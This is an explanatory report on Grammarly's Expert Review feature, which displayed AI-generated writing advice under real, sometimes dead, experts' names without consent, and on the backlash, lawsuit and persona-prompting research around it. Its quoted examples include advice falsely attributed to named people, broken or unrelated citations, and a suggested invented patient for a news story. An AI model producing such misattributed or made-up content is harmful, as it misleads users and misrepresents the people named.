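# Grammarly's Expert Review and the use of real scholars' names for AI feedback

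## What was Expert Review, and who made it?

Expert Review was a feature of Grammarly, a widely used program that checks and corrects writing. It used AI to generate comments on a user's draft and displayed each comment under the name of a real person, such as a novelist, historian or newspaper reporter. Some of these people were dead, and the company apparently did not seek anyone's permission. Grammarly launched the feature in August 2025. The company, by then renamed Superhuman, switched it off on 11 March 2026 after a week of public criticism. The journalist Julia Angwin, whose name had appeared in the feature, sued the company the same day.

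### The company

Grammarly began in 2009 as a tool for catching spelling and grammar mistakes. Most people know it as a browser extension that suggests corrections to what they type in an email or on a web page. The basic version is free, and subscribers get extra features such as help with rewriting sentences, adjusting tone and checking for plagiarism.

Grammarly has 40 million daily users and earns $700 million a year, according to company figures that Julia Angwin (2026) quoted in *Class Action Complaint*, the document that opened her lawsuit. The company's publicity sometimes describes the 40 million as daily users and sometimes just as "people". Many of the users are students. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), many British and American universities hold subscriptions and direct their students to the program,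 and the company lists Stanford, Boston University and the University of Pennsylvania among its clients.

Large language models put this business under pressure. A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt, the instruction or question a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They can correct a paragraph, as older grammar checkers did, but they can also shorten it, reorganise it or criticise its argument. The technology journalist Casey Newton wrote in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* that a standalone writing assistant had been a fine business in 2009 but was a "commodity feature" by 2026. He added that Grammarly was reselling the output of models from OpenAI and other providers at a markup.

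Newton reads the company's recent purchases as its answer to this problem. In December 2024, Grammarly (2024) announced plans to buy Coda, which makes a shared online workspace for teams, and to appoint Coda's chief executive and co-founder, Shishir Mehrotra, as its own chief executive. Grammarly told customers that he had previously held senior posts at Microsoft and at Google, mostly at YouTube. Mehrotra would have to answer for Expert Review in 2026.

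In May 2025, the investment firm General Catalyst provided Grammarly with about $1 billion on unusual terms. Grammarly sold no shares and instead promised to repay the money along with a percentage of the sales it generated by spending it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly acquires email client developer Superhuman* (2025). In mid-2025, the company bought Superhuman, an email program with shortcuts for people who get a lot of messages. Investors had valued Superhuman at $850 million in 2021, and it had about $35 million in annual revenue when Grammarly bought it.

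In October 2025, Grammarly renamed itself Superhuman, after the email company it had bought. Grammarly (2025) presented the change as a step towards becoming a "productivity platform", with four products under one brand: Grammarly, Coda, the email program (now Superhuman Mail) and a new assistant, Superhuman Go, that works across a user's browser tabs and apps. Grammarly is now a product owned by Superhuman. Before the change, the company and the product were both called Grammarly, which is why accounts of Expert Review attribute it sometimes to Grammarly and sometimes to Superhuman.

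### The launch

Expert Review came out about two months before the company changed its name. On 18 August 2025, Grammarly announced eight "AI agents" and a new document editor, docs, where people could use them while writing.

Grammarly used the word "agent" more loosely than AI researchers, who usually mean a system that pursues a goal through a series of steps with some independence. Grammarly's *Deliver your best work with AI agents* defines agents as "digital helpers that can perform tasks for you", and distinguishes them from chatbots because they take account of what the user is working on and can act on it. In practice, each agent did one job at the press of a button, without the user having to write a prompt. Newton described such tools as "a ChatGPT prompt turned into a button". One agent predicted how a professor or manager would react to a draft, and another estimated its grade.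 Others found citations, proofread, paraphrased, checked for plagiarism, or judged whether AI had written the text.

Expert Review was fourth on the announcement's list. Its one-sentence description promised subject-matter expertise and feedback suited to the user's topic, for writing that had to meet academic or professional standards. In an example further down, a marketing director uses Expert Review to align a product launch with current industry practice. The announcement didn't mention real people, so readers had no reason to expect Stephen King's name in the feature.

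The company did, however, show the names publicly. By September 2025 it had a product page, Grammarly's *Expert Review*, under the heading "Feedback inspired by real experts", and a help page had screenshots with famous names in them. In *Grammarly’s sloppelganger saga*, a retrospective for the technology site The Verge, Stevie Bonifield (2026) called the launch quiet and wrote that the feature attracted little attention until the first week of March 2026.

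Expert Review launched in August 2025. The press release is dated 18 August 2025 and Angwin's complaint gives the same month, so the feature was live for a little under seven months. AInauten's *Grammarly is using our identities without permission*, an online news summary, wrongly puts the launch in August 2024. The copy of the release on the company's own website does not help date the feature. Grammarly (2025) still announces eight agents there but lists seven, apparently because someone later removed Expert Review. The website copy also no longer describes the marketing director using Expert Review, and it has "high-quality assistance" in place of the original's "expert assistance".

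Angwin's complaint describes a tool for paying customers at $12 a month, and Newton gives the same price as $144 a year. That price covered a whole Grammarly subscription, of which Expert Review was one part. According to the product page in September 2025, free users could get up to five suggestions a day and subscribers had unlimited use. It is unclear whether the free allowance lasted until March 2026, since Newton tested the feature through a trial of the paid version and Times Higher Education described it as a tool for paid users. The company began offering docs and its agents to business and university customers only in November 2025, in a test version.

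### What the user saw

The steps are clearest in Angwin's case, because her complaint and later writing describe the screens in detail. She is an investigative journalist who has reported on privacy and technology for 25 years and founded the newsrooms The Markup and Proof News. A friend sent her screenshots and videos of Expert Review being used on a news article about hospital websites that passed sensitive patient information to Facebook.

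A user opened a draft in docs or pasted one in, then clicked the Expert Review icon in the panel on the right. While the software worked, it displayed "reading your text", then "finding experts to review your piece", and then a line for each person, such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short description underneath. Angwin's description identified her as an investigative journalist, a Pulitzer Prize finalist and a former editor-in-chief of The Markup.

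Comments then appeared beside particular passages of the draft. Angwin (2026), in *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, compared them to the bubbles that hold a colleague's notes on a Word or Google document. Each bore the expert's name, and Bonifield noticed a check mark alongside, much like the badge social networks give verified accounts. Bonifield never found out what the mark was supposed to verify. The comments were brief instructions. Those under Angwin's name included "Sharpen the opening", "Frame legal stakes succinctly" and "Clarify the 'so what' after each finding".

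Clicking on a comment opened a fuller suggestion and a statement that the expert had "inspired" it. Sometimes this statement cited a particular work. When Newton tried the feature on a colleague's report of a protest, he received advice about sensory detail under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. The explanation below the advice credited Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*.

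The last step was a button that put new text into the draft. For the article about hospitals, the software suggested replacing the first sentence with a story about an invented patient called Laura, who books an appointment on her hospital's website, unaware that details of her treatment are going to Facebook. One click would have put her in a news report, on what looked like the advice of a prize-winning reporter. Another passage offered under Angwin's name included the speculation that Meta, Facebook's owner, might be "quietly leveraging this intimate information to refine ad targeting". Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026) reproduces it from an essay Angwin wrote for the New York Times.

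On its product page, the company addressed whether using Expert Review was cheating. It said that the feature existed to help people revise, not to do the work for them, and that students should check with their instructors. On the same page, it also said that users could revise the draft themselves or let Expert Review "rework things" for them.

Users seem to have had less control over the choice of expert as time went on. In September 2025 the product page described a "Choose Experts" button that let users accept the recommended names, pick a subject area or type in any name. By 9 March 2026 Newton could find no way to request a particular reviewer. He could only click on topic tags that the software had generated from the draft, and he could not make his own name appear, although other journalists had seen it in the feature. Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic had the same experience, even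 after pasting in numerous articles of her own. Writers therefore had no reliable way to find out whether Grammarly was using their names.

### The disclaimer

Grammarly described the experts' role in loose terms that varied from place to place, and never stated outright that they had read anyone's draft. On the help page, the company promised "insights from leading professionals, authors, and subject-matter experts". In its online agent store, Superhuman compared *Expert Review* to "having trusted expert reviewers by your side". The key word in the suggestions themselves was "inspired".

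Grammarly also included a formal disclaimer that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not "indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement by those individuals or entities". Newton found it a few hundred words down the support page. Bonifield saw it in the feature's side panel and thought it was easy to miss.

The placement of the disclaimers matters because people can use a writing tool without reading its support page. Newton examined a comment under the name of Kara Swisher, a well-known Silicon Valley reporter. Her name appeared in blue next to the text, and nothing beside it indicated that the words were Grammarly's. Users would have seen a disclaimer of some kind only if they read the side panel carefully or opened the full suggestion.

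### The people named

Superhuman has not published a list of the people whose names Expert Review attached to its advice (the "named experts"). Angwin says in her complaint that there are at least hundreds of them, and she hopes to obtain a full list from the company through the lawsuit. Outsiders know only what appeared in the company's screenshots and what users happened to see.

Some of the names were famous outside their own fields, including Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Many belonged to academics. Times Higher Education mentions the psychologist Steven Pinker and "more obscure academics". Newton came across the names of Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of how companies have developed AI. There were many journalists, including Kashmir Hill of the New York Times and several of Bonifield's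 colleagues at The Verge. The complaint also mentions lawyers, and its examples include Julie Brill, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

Expert Review presented dead experts in the same way as living ones. The help page showed the name of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996, and Angwin found her name alongside that of the feminist writer bell hooks, who died in 2021. Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited*, a review of the program's newer tools, reports that an old student paper on one of Plato's dialogues received a suggestion supposedly inspired by the American philosopher John Dewey, who died in 1952.

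In each of these cases the subject of the draft determined the names. According to the product page, the software selected experts to suit the context and goals of a piece of writing, and changed them as the piece changed. This matches reporters' tests, in which drafts of Verge articles brought up Verge staff and Newton's columns about the technology industry brought up its best-known critics. A scholar's name was therefore most likely to appear to people writing in that scholar's own field, who might well be former students or colleagues.

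## How did the criticism begin, and how did it end the feature?

The public criticism began around 1 March 2026, when the medieval historian Verena Krebs posted a screenshot showing David Abulafia, who had died five weeks earlier, among the experts in Expert Review. Within ten days of her post, Superhuman had apologised and withdrawn the feature.

### The first posts

Abulafia was a historian of the Mediterranean at the University of Cambridge. He joined Gonville & Caius, a Cambridge college, as a research fellow in 1974, aged 24, and stayed for more than 51 years, according to the college's *David Abulafia (1949-2026)* (2026). He was an emeritus professor when he died at 76. He died on 24 January, according to *David Abulafia (1949 - 2026)* (2026) by Academia Europaea, a European academy to which he belonged, and the college announced his death on 27 January.

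Krebs holds a chair in medieval history at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. She mainly studies the late medieval kingdom of Ethiopia and its links with the Mediterranean, and she co-directs Bochum's Centre for Mediterranean Studies. Because the software chose experts to suit the draft, Abulafia's name was likely to come up for a text in her field.

The blog Superpunch (2026) copied the wording of her post without naming her. She wrote that she was using Grammarly "for the first time in forever". As a non-native speaker who publishes mostly in English, she had once relied on it to check her prepositions and flag sentences that were too long. Now it offered to "summon colleagues both living and dead" to review her work.

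Two other historians helped spread the news. Vanessa Heggie, who teaches the history of science and medicine at the University of Birmingham, wrote on LinkedIn that Grammarly was making "little LLMs" out of academics' work and trading on their names without explicit permission. Claire Aubin, who hosts a history podcast, called the feature "among the most cursed" things Aubin had seen in academia in a post on the social network Bluesky. The technology news site Futurism, which covered the story the same week, reported that Aubin's post went viral.

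The order of the three posts is uncertain. Futurism credits Krebs with raising the matter first and dates her post to "Sunday", which would be 1 March. TechRound, another news site, also begins with her, but it uses the same quotations as Futurism and may simply have followed its account, so the evidence that Krebs was first is mainly Futurism's report. Neither site dates Heggie's or Aubin's post. Superpunch reproduces a second unsigned post, most likely Aubin's, about "miniature LLMs" and experts like Abulafia, "who died less than two months ago". "Miniature LLMs" is so close to Heggie's "little LLMs" that one of the two had probably read the other's post, but this doesn't show who wrote first.

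### Seven quiet months

Expert Review had been running for more than six months when Krebs posted. In The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* (2026), an interview for the podcast Decoder, Mehrotra said it had gone unnoticed because hardly anyone used it, calling it "a fairly buried feature" with "very little usage". He gave no figures, and he had good reason to make the feature sound small because a lawsuit was pending over the company's use of people's names. Still, a heavily used tool with Stephen King's name in it would probably have been noticed sooner.

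Low use can't be the whole explanation, because some people saw the names and the news still didn't spread. Jill Walker Rettberg, a scholar who studies AI-generated stories, had signed up to test Grammarly's citation finder. In *Grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars* (2026), she recalled her surprise at finding the names of real people on the expert reviews, including Kate Crawford, who writes about the politics of AI, and Helen Sword, who writes about academic prose. Her earliest screenshots date from 18 February, so she may well have seen the names before Krebs did. She published her account only on 12 March, the day after the feature closed.

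Rettberg suspected that few of the academics she followed used Grammarly, since she had seen so few examples from them even after the story broke. If so, the people who could recognise the names, and who had most reason to object, seldom saw the feature. Students, who make up much of Grammarly's audience, might easily have assumed that the professors had agreed to take part.

The named experts learned largely by luck that Grammarly was using their names. Kishonna Gray, a scholar of video games, found out while visiting Rettberg in early March. They had Grammarly write a thousand-word essay on black game studies and then asked for an expert review, in which Gray's name appeared. Rettberg could not get the software to produce her own name.

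People who had watched Grammarly add one AI feature after another for several years may also have paid little attention to Expert Review. Defector's *Vindicated at last in my years long loathing of Grammarly* mentions an Instagram caption generator and a button that promised to make a text more diplomatic, friendly or confident, and dismisses them all as run-of-the-mill bluster. Krebs, by contrast, returned to the program after a long time away, expecting a grammar checker.

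### From historians to journalists

WIRED, an American technology magazine, took the story beyond universities on Wednesday 4 March, when it reported that Expert Review was giving feedback in the names of dead professors and living celebrities such as King and Neil deGrasse Tyson. In a passage that Language Log reproduces, WIRED said the people listed "have nothing to do with this process" and quoted the company's disclaimer as evidence.

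Up to this point, the outrage had centred on the feature's use of dead people. Futurism reported accusations of "necromancy", and WIRED's headline referred to reviews from favourite authors "dead or alive". The focus changed on Friday 6 March, when Bonifield tried the feature for The Verge and found that its experts included Bonifield's boss, editor-in-chief Nilay Patel, and three of Patel's colleagues, David Pierce, Tom Warren and Sean Hollister.

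Bonifield also found the names of journalists at many other publications. The list, which Newton quotes in full, included Mark Gurman and Jason Schreier of Bloomberg, Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, Wes Fenlon of PC Gamer and Lauren Goode of WIRED, which had broken the story two days earlier. Some descriptions gave outdated job titles. Bonifield pointed out that the company could have avoided such mistakes by asking these people for permission.

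Superhuman did not apologise at this stage. When The Verge asked whether the company had considered notifying the people it named, Alex Gay, a marketing vice-president, replied that they appeared because their published work was public and "widely cited".

The discovery gave several reporters a personal stake in a story they could publish themselves. Newton, Tiffany and Fenlon all wrote about their own involvement, and Patel soon questioned Mehrotra in person. On the same Friday, The A.V. Club's *Grammarly's AI is recruiting writers, alive and dead* brought the news to readers who come mostly for film and television rather than software.

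### The opt-out

Newton learned from The Verge's report that he was in the feature. The following Monday, 9 March, he tested it and published his column on Platformer, his technology industry newsletter. The company had declined his request to interview Mehrotra but told him that experts who objected could have their names removed by emailing a dedicated address.

Sources differ by a day on when this inbox opened. Newton printed the address on 9 March, and Angwin remembers reading his column that Monday night. *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission* (Bonifield, 2026) dates the inbox to 10 March, and the later retrospective in The Verge repeats that date. Both dates may be right. Newton wrote that the company "will allow" experts to opt out, so it could have told him on Monday and started accepting requests on Tuesday. Either way, the company had offered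 the opt-out by 9 March.

Superhuman's statement to Newton shows that it still meant to keep the feature. The company thanked critics for their "thoughtful questions" and agreed that it could improve the product for users and experts. It said it wanted experts to have "greater control over whether their name is used", and that its goal was "to improve Expert Review" accordingly.

An opt-out could help only people who knew that Grammarly was using their names. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) remarked sarcastically that the opt-out must have been a great relief to the dead and to living writers who did not follow AI news. Abulafia, whose name had started the controversy, had died and so could not opt out by email.

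### The shutdown and the apology

On 11 March, Superhuman dropped the opt-out and announced it was disabling Expert Review. Ailian Gan, its director of product management, told The Verge that the company had "clearly missed the mark". "We are sorry and will do things differently going forward," she said. The company said it would "reimagine" the feature and give experts real control over how it represented them, including the choice not to appear.

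Mehrotra published a longer apology on LinkedIn. He wrote that over the past week the company had received "valid critical feedback" from experts who felt that the agent had misrepresented their voices. He said Expert Review was meant to introduce users to influential ideas and help experts "build deeper relationships with their fans", but acknowledged that the company "fell short on this". He apologised and promised to rethink the company's approach.

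Mehrotra's statement reads as an apology for a product that failed in its purpose. He acknowledged the complaint that the advice misrepresented people, but he did not say that the company should have asked before using their names. He came closest when he described a future in which experts would "choose to participate" and control their own business model. By then he was promoting Superhuman's plan to let outsiders build their own agents for the platform, which he hoped experts would do. According to Bonifield, commenters on his post remained furious.

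### The lawsuit on the same day

Angwin filed her lawsuit on the day of the shutdown, and people still disagree about which came first. Her own newsletter says she filed on a Thursday, which would be 12 March, but this appears to be a mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) says she filed on Wednesday, Times Higher Education gives the date as 11 March, and Angwin says the company announced the shutdown on the day she filed.

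The better evidence suggests that the shutdown became public before the lawsuit did. Times Higher Education reported that Superhuman made its announcement "earlier on 11 March". Engadget first reported the shutdown and added the lawsuit in an update at 5:34 that afternoon, New York time. Bonifield's report of the shutdown does not mention a lawsuit. These reports don't establish when Angwin's lawyers filed the complaint, since a court can receive a document before journalists hear of it.

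Other accounts put the lawsuit before the shutdown. SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly shuts down ‘Expert Review’ after pushback from the real experts* (2026) reported on the evening of 11 March that the company had disabled the feature "soon after" Angwin sued, and Rettberg wrote the next day that the shutdown followed the lawsuit. Neither cites a time or a source for this order. They may have inferred it because news of the two events arrived almost together.

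In the Decoder interview, Patel told Mehrotra that the company had discontinued the feature only after Angwin sued. "That's not true, Nilay," Mehrotra answered, and said that the company had announced the shutdown "well before there was a lawsuit". He is probably right that the announcement came first, but "well before" is an exaggeration, since the lawsuit was filed the same day.

### Why the company changed course

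Even if the company shut the feature down before Angwin sued, it might have expected legal trouble. She had read Newton's column on Monday night and publicly complained about the feature on Bluesky before filing the lawsuit. After her complaint, a friend suggested that she look into the law on using people's names and likenesses. She hired Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought cases based on her earlier reporting. In her accounts, she does not say whether he contacted Superhuman before filing, and there is no direct evidence that the company knew of her plans.

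Mehrotra says he had paid no attention to the feature until people complained. A handful of experts asked to opt out, he told Patel, and the company let them. He then examined Expert Review and concluded that it was "off-strategy". A product manager and a couple of engineers had built it, in a company of about 1,500 people. This account is convenient for a chief executive, because it makes the feature the work of a small team and the shutdown his own decision. But it does fit the timing, since on Monday the company still planned to improve Expert Review, and by Wednesday it had decided to disable it.

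Superhuman had little to gain by keeping the feature. If Mehrotra is right about how few people used it, closing it did the company almost no harm, whereas keeping it meant more coverage from reporters who had found their own or their colleagues' names in it. It also meant antagonising the people Mehrotra hoped to recruit for his new platform. And he had an awkward interview ahead. About a month before it took place, and before the criticism began, he had agreed to appear on Patel's podcast. Patel wondered whether he would still turn up. By the time he did, Mehrotra could say that the feature was bad and that he had already removed it.

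Public criticism is enough to explain the reversal, and the company's own statements reflect every stage of that criticism. The lawsuit's role is harder to judge. In the subtitle of his follow-up column, *I have been released from my responsibilities as an unwilling editor* (2026), Newton credited both the chief executive's "overdue reflections" and the class action with ending Expert Review. Whatever its role in the removal, the lawsuit may have made it harder for Superhuman to bring the feature back in its old form.

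Mehrotra had spoken of reimagining Expert Review, so it seemed possible that the feature would return. It was still offline when Bonifield published the retrospective in The Verge. Writing, Rhetoric, and AI (2026), a blog on the teaching of writing, dates the article to 5 April. Its title called the affair a "sloppelganger saga", using a word Ingrid Burrington had used on Bluesky for Grammarly's imitation experts. The word combines "doppelganger" with "slop", the usual insult for poor material made with AI.

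## Did the tool imitate the people it named, and how well?

Expert Review probably imitated the people it named only superficially. The evidence suggests that Grammarly sent a user's draft and a person's name to a general-purpose LLM and asked for the kind of advice that person would give, without building a model of anyone. The advice testers published was mostly sensible but ordinary, and little of it resembled the named experts' own work. These conclusions are tentative because Superhuman has never explained in detail how the feature worked and the published tests were small and informal.

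### How to make an LLM write like someone

Vanessa Heggie's phrase "little LLMs" suggests that Grammarly had built a separate model from each scholar's writings. Developers can do something like this, but there are easier ways to imitate a writer, and each method leaves different traces that users can notice.

The easiest method is persona prompting, instructing a general LLM to answer as a given person or in that person's manner. Newton gives the example of pasting a draft into a chatbot and typing "edit this the way Casey Newton would". A company can put the same kind of instruction behind a button, so that the user never sees it. Its software adds a name to a stored instruction and sends it with the user's draft to the model, which replies based on patterns it learned in training. If the training data contained a lot by and about the person, the reply may be a recognisable imitation. If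 it contained very little, as it might for an obscure academic, the model will usually still reply, but often with comments that anyone in the field might make.

Persona prompting doesn't change the model, and the model doesn't look anything up. Users would therefore get fluent advice under almost any name, but some facts might be outdated because the training data stop at a certain point. References to books and articles might also be wrong or invented.

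Retrieval adds a search before the model answers. The software looks for documents by or about the person, in a database or on the web, and copies relevant passages into the prompt. For John Carreyrou, it might find an interview in which he explains how he opens a chapter, and tell the model to base its advice on that. If this worked well, the user would see links to the right document, and the document would support the advice.

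Fine-tuning means training an existing LLM further on chosen texts, for example one author's complete works. The developer cuts the works into short examples, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output is closer to those examples. This produces a separate version of the model for each author, which is roughly what "little LLM" implies, although each version is usually as large as the original. Users would notice the difference mainly in the style of any rewritten sentences. They would also have to choose from a fixed list of people, because the developer must prepare each version in advance.

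Grammarly could have afforded to fine-tune a model on each expert. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a median cost of $81 to fine-tune a model on one author and generate 100,000 words with it. At that price, 500 experts would cost about $40,000, a trivial sum for a company of Grammarly's size. Obtaining every expert's complete works would have been the bigger obstacle.

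### What Grammarly probably did

Shishir Mehrotra gave the fullest account of how the feature chose names and produced feedback in his interview with The Verge. Nilay Patel asked him whether the feature used a set group of names or made them up. "It came right from the popular LLMs," Mehrotra said. He compared the feature to giving Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT a piece of writing, asking it to recommend the most useful people to comment, and then asking it to produce feedback using their "most interesting works."

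The company had said much the same to the newspaper columnist Michael Hiltzik, who wanted to know whether Expert Review offered his own name. In *Why an AI firm known for fighting plagiarism has real authors*, he reports that Grammarly told him only that its "data on experts was sourced from third-party LLMs" and that the software selected people for their expertise in the topic.

Both statements describe persona prompting. Mehrotra had a legal reason to make the feature sound ordinary, but his comparison was unflattering because it meant subscribers were paying for something they could have got by typing a prompt into a chatbot. The screens also fit his description. They displayed a message about finding experts, then one about "applying ideas" from each of them, which could have been one prompt asking for suitable names and another asking for comments. In September 2025 the product page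 had invited users to type in any name they liked, which is easy to offer with prompts but would be impossible with models prepared in advance. The outdated job titles that The Verge found would also be expected from an LLM trained on old web pages.

When Bonifield and colleagues clicked on the source links, many were broken or led to unrelated articles. An LLM can easily produce broken links when it generates web addresses without looking them up. But some of the links led to copies of paywalled Verge stories on web archiving sites. The address of an archived page usually contains a date stamp or a string of random characters, which a model is unlikely to reproduce correctly from its training alone, so the software may have searched the web at some stage.

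Even if it did, the search may not have influenced the advice. The archived stories contained nothing about editing, according to Bonifield. Perhaps the model wrote the advice first and the software then looked for something to cite. That would be close to the reverse of retrieval, in which the answer draws on a document found first.

Grammarly's marketing suggested a more careful process. Hiltzik quotes an archived copy of the product page, which promised feedback "drawing on insights from subject-matter experts and trusted publications" and described software that "cross-referenced" the user's writing with relevant experts. Customers could reasonably have concluded that the software consulted the experts' publications, but the faulty links suggest that if it did, it did so badly.

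"Little LLMs" was therefore probably the wrong description of the technology, but Heggie's complaint that Grammarly was exploiting academics' work doesn't depend on that phrase. A general LLM can imitate a scholar only because its developer trained it on text by or about that scholar, and Newton thinks such models have already been trained on most of his published work. But if Grammarly relied on other companies' LLMs, those companies did the training. Bonifield's statement that Superhuman itself "ingested" the experts' work goes further than the evidence.

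Superhuman has not disclosed which models it used, how it worded the prompts or whether it gave the models any of the experts' writing. It also hasn't explained whether an LLM chose new names for every draft or Grammarly kept a list that an LLM had produced earlier. Either method could explain why people had such trouble getting the tool to name them. Kaitlyn Tiffany's editor at The Atlantic used Claude and ChatGPT to write fake essays in the hope of getting her name, but failed, according to a passage from her article on Language Log. Mehrotra said the company had logged every use of the feature, though not sorted by name, and expected to have to produce the records in Julia Angwin's lawsuit.

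### The headline advice under Nilay Patel's name

The best-documented comment is one that Patel read aloud to Mehrotra. The software generated it under Patel's name for the headline of a story about a product launch, apparently of a smartwatch. The comment recommended raising the stakes with more emotional language, followed by a question about which "emotional or stakes-based words" would show why the launch was important at that moment.

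The software's stated reason was that Patel, as editor-in-chief of The Verge and co-host of its podcast The Vergecast, emphasised compelling headlines that conveyed urgency. It cited The Vergecast as its source.

The job titles were correct, but Patel rejected everything else. He told Mehrotra that in more than 15 years as an editor he had never said anything like this, and that The Vergecast was not a show about editing headlines. He has hosted the podcast long enough that he could have forgotten a remark. But the explanation, as he read it out, cited no particular episode, so a user had no practical way to check it.

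An LLM could have written the whole comment from Patel's job title alone. Editors-in-chief care about headlines, and writers are often told to make headlines urgent. The comment required no knowledge of The Verge, whose readers might well find an emotional headline about a smartwatch ridiculous.

Mehrotra did not defend the advice. He agreed with Patel that it was "really hard to distill what you would do as an editor" from published work. A published article doesn't show what the editor cut or which question led the writer to start again, so even every article Patel ever edited would show an LLM very little of his editing.

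### Carreyrou and Swisher on a protest story

Newton could compare the tool with a human editor because he had himself edited the same draft, an account by his colleague Ella Markianos of a protest at OpenAI. He had suggested tightening the opening and cutting some exposition, and wondered whether the protest could lead into a larger story about the backlash against AI. He and Markianos then passed the draft back and forth several times.

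Expert Review, using John Carreyrou's name, advised opening with sensory imagery such as "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air". Its explanation was that his book *Bad Blood* immerses readers in vivid detail before getting to "dates and context". But the book opens with a date. Its prologue is headed "November 17, 2006", and the first sentence introduces an executive who has good news for his team. The explanation sounds like a description of narrative non-fiction in general, with Carreyrou's title added. The suggested details were also risky for a reporter, since there is no sign that the software had information about whether anyone at the protest had chanted or used chalk.

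A comment under Kara Swisher's name recommended a narrative digression that Newton thought would add little. The software listed her podcast as its inspiration. Newton, who often gets advice from the real Swisher, found no likeness. He wrote that her suggestions are blunt and funny, and that this one was neither. But he was angry with Grammarly at the time and had no reason to be generous.

### Gray, Dewey and Samuelson on academic subjects

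Jill Walker Rettberg and Kishonna Gray tried the tool on an essay they had generated about black game studies, a subject that Gray knows better than almost anyone. The comment under Gray's name advised the writer to be more precise about time. When they clicked for an example, the tool proposed adding "In the early 2000s".

The software's reason was that Gray's scholarship is situated, meaning it connects people's experiences to the circumstances in which they occur. Rettberg thought this was a fair description. Gray relates what black players experience to events of the time, such as the Black Lives Matter movement or Gamergate, the online harassment campaign that began in 2014. But adding a vague date to a sentence doesn't situate it in this sense. The model had apparently learned something true about Gray's work but didn't apply it. Rettberg considered the advice reasonable in itself but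 the comments as a whole bland.

Carleton College's reviewer, Kieran Barker, reached a similar verdict in October 2025, more than four months before the controversy. The tool used John Dewey's name to suggest that Barker's old paper about Plato illustrate Socrates's argument with a modern example. The advice loosely fits Dewey's belief that education should build on students' own experience, but any writing tutor might give it. Barker called it "not bad advice per se, but also not expert-level advice". He also complained that the suggestions followed a paper's subject and ignored its author's aims.

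Barker found a cruder version of this fault in another Grammarly tool, the AI grader, which predicts the grade and comments a particular instructor would give. The grader tended to judge a paper by how much it discussed the instructor's speciality. It might predict, for example, that an English professor who worked on Russian literature would mark down an essay on Shakespeare for neglecting Tolstoy, and Barker insisted that he was not exaggerating. Both tools seem to have represented people mainly by their subjects.

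An expert's subject can sometimes be enough for the tool to produce a useful comment. Laura Hazard Owen tested the feature for a website that covers journalism. Nieman Lab's *Grammarly AI expert review controversy* (2026), which summarises her findings, reports that the names that came up included Marty Baron, a former editor of the Washington Post, and the media critic Margaret Sullivan. *A lot of journalism folks are offering editing advice* describes what happened when Owen ran an early draft of the story through Grammarly. A comment in the style of Pamela Samuelson, a legal scholar who specialises in digital copyright, raised an issue about the names the feature used. Samuelson might have raised the same issue, as might any lawyer, but the software had at least picked a suitable expert and a point within her field.

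### Placeholder text

The copy editor Benjamin Dreyer pasted lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text, into Expert Review, and the feature still offered tips attributed to writers including Stephen King. This account comes from Ground News' *Grammarly pulls AI tool mimicking Stephen King and other writers*, an AI-written summary of the news coverage that does not reproduce the tips.

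A human editor would have pointed out that the text was meaningless. If the summary is accurate, Expert Review lacked even a basic check for whether there was anything to review, and it could attach King's name to comments unrelated to the text. It could still respond to the content of real drafts. Its comment on the protest story, for instance, mentioned chants and glass towers.

### One kind of advice under many names

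The software gave similar advice under the names of four journalists who do very different work, telling writers to add drama. It told them to open with sensory imagery under Carreyrou's name, to put emotional words in the headline under Patel's, and to add another piece of narrative under Swisher's. A comment under Angwin's name, which Language Log quotes from her New York Times essay, was "Lead with personal stakes to boost immediacy".

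The mismatch was greater for Angwin. The software illustrated its advice to her friend with Laura, the invented hospital patient, but an investigative reporter can't make up a patient. If the software had captured anything important about how Angwin works, it would have suggested that her friend find a real one.

The tests can't establish how good the feature was on average. None of the accounts gives the total number of comments received, so the proportion that were apt is unknown. Most of the testers were journalists, several of them had found their own or their friends' names in the feature, and reporters naturally publish the most striking examples. Barker's review is less prone to this bias because he wrote it before the scandal and had no personal stake. His verdict that the advice was basic but not bad is probably the fairest summary of the comments that testers published.

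The tests also do not show how much difference a name made. A researcher could measure this by giving the tool the same draft several times, with a different expert attached each time, and asking people who know those experts to match the comments to the names. The researcher could also include comments generated without a name and comments written by the experts themselves, for comparison. If people matched the comments no better than chance, the names had no recognizable effect on them. The published tests did not include such a comparison.

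### Do expert personas improve an LLM's answers?

Even if the advice didn't resemble anyone's, asking the model to act as an expert might have improved it. Researchers have tested this idea with types of expert, such as "an expert in maths", rather than particular people. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine LLMs on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually either improved performance or made no significant difference.

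Later results were less encouraging. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), researchers tried 12 personas, eight of them experts in areas such as writing, maths and coding. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the model scored 71.6% without a persona and 68.0% with a minimal expert persona, which lowered the score least. Personas also lowered its scores for open-ended answers in the humanities, maths and coding. The researchers attribute this to the extra instructions about how to behave, which they say can interfere with a model's use of factual knowledge it acquired early in training.

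Editing is closer to giving advice than to sitting an exam, and personas may help more with advice. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 1,140 open-ended questions under four conditions: no role, a general instruction to be an expert in the field, and two methods of choosing a specific role from a set of 38. Role prompts worked best for advice, and in medicine and psychology. Plain prompts worked better for explaining concepts in law, finance, science and technology, where readers needed a short, clear answer.

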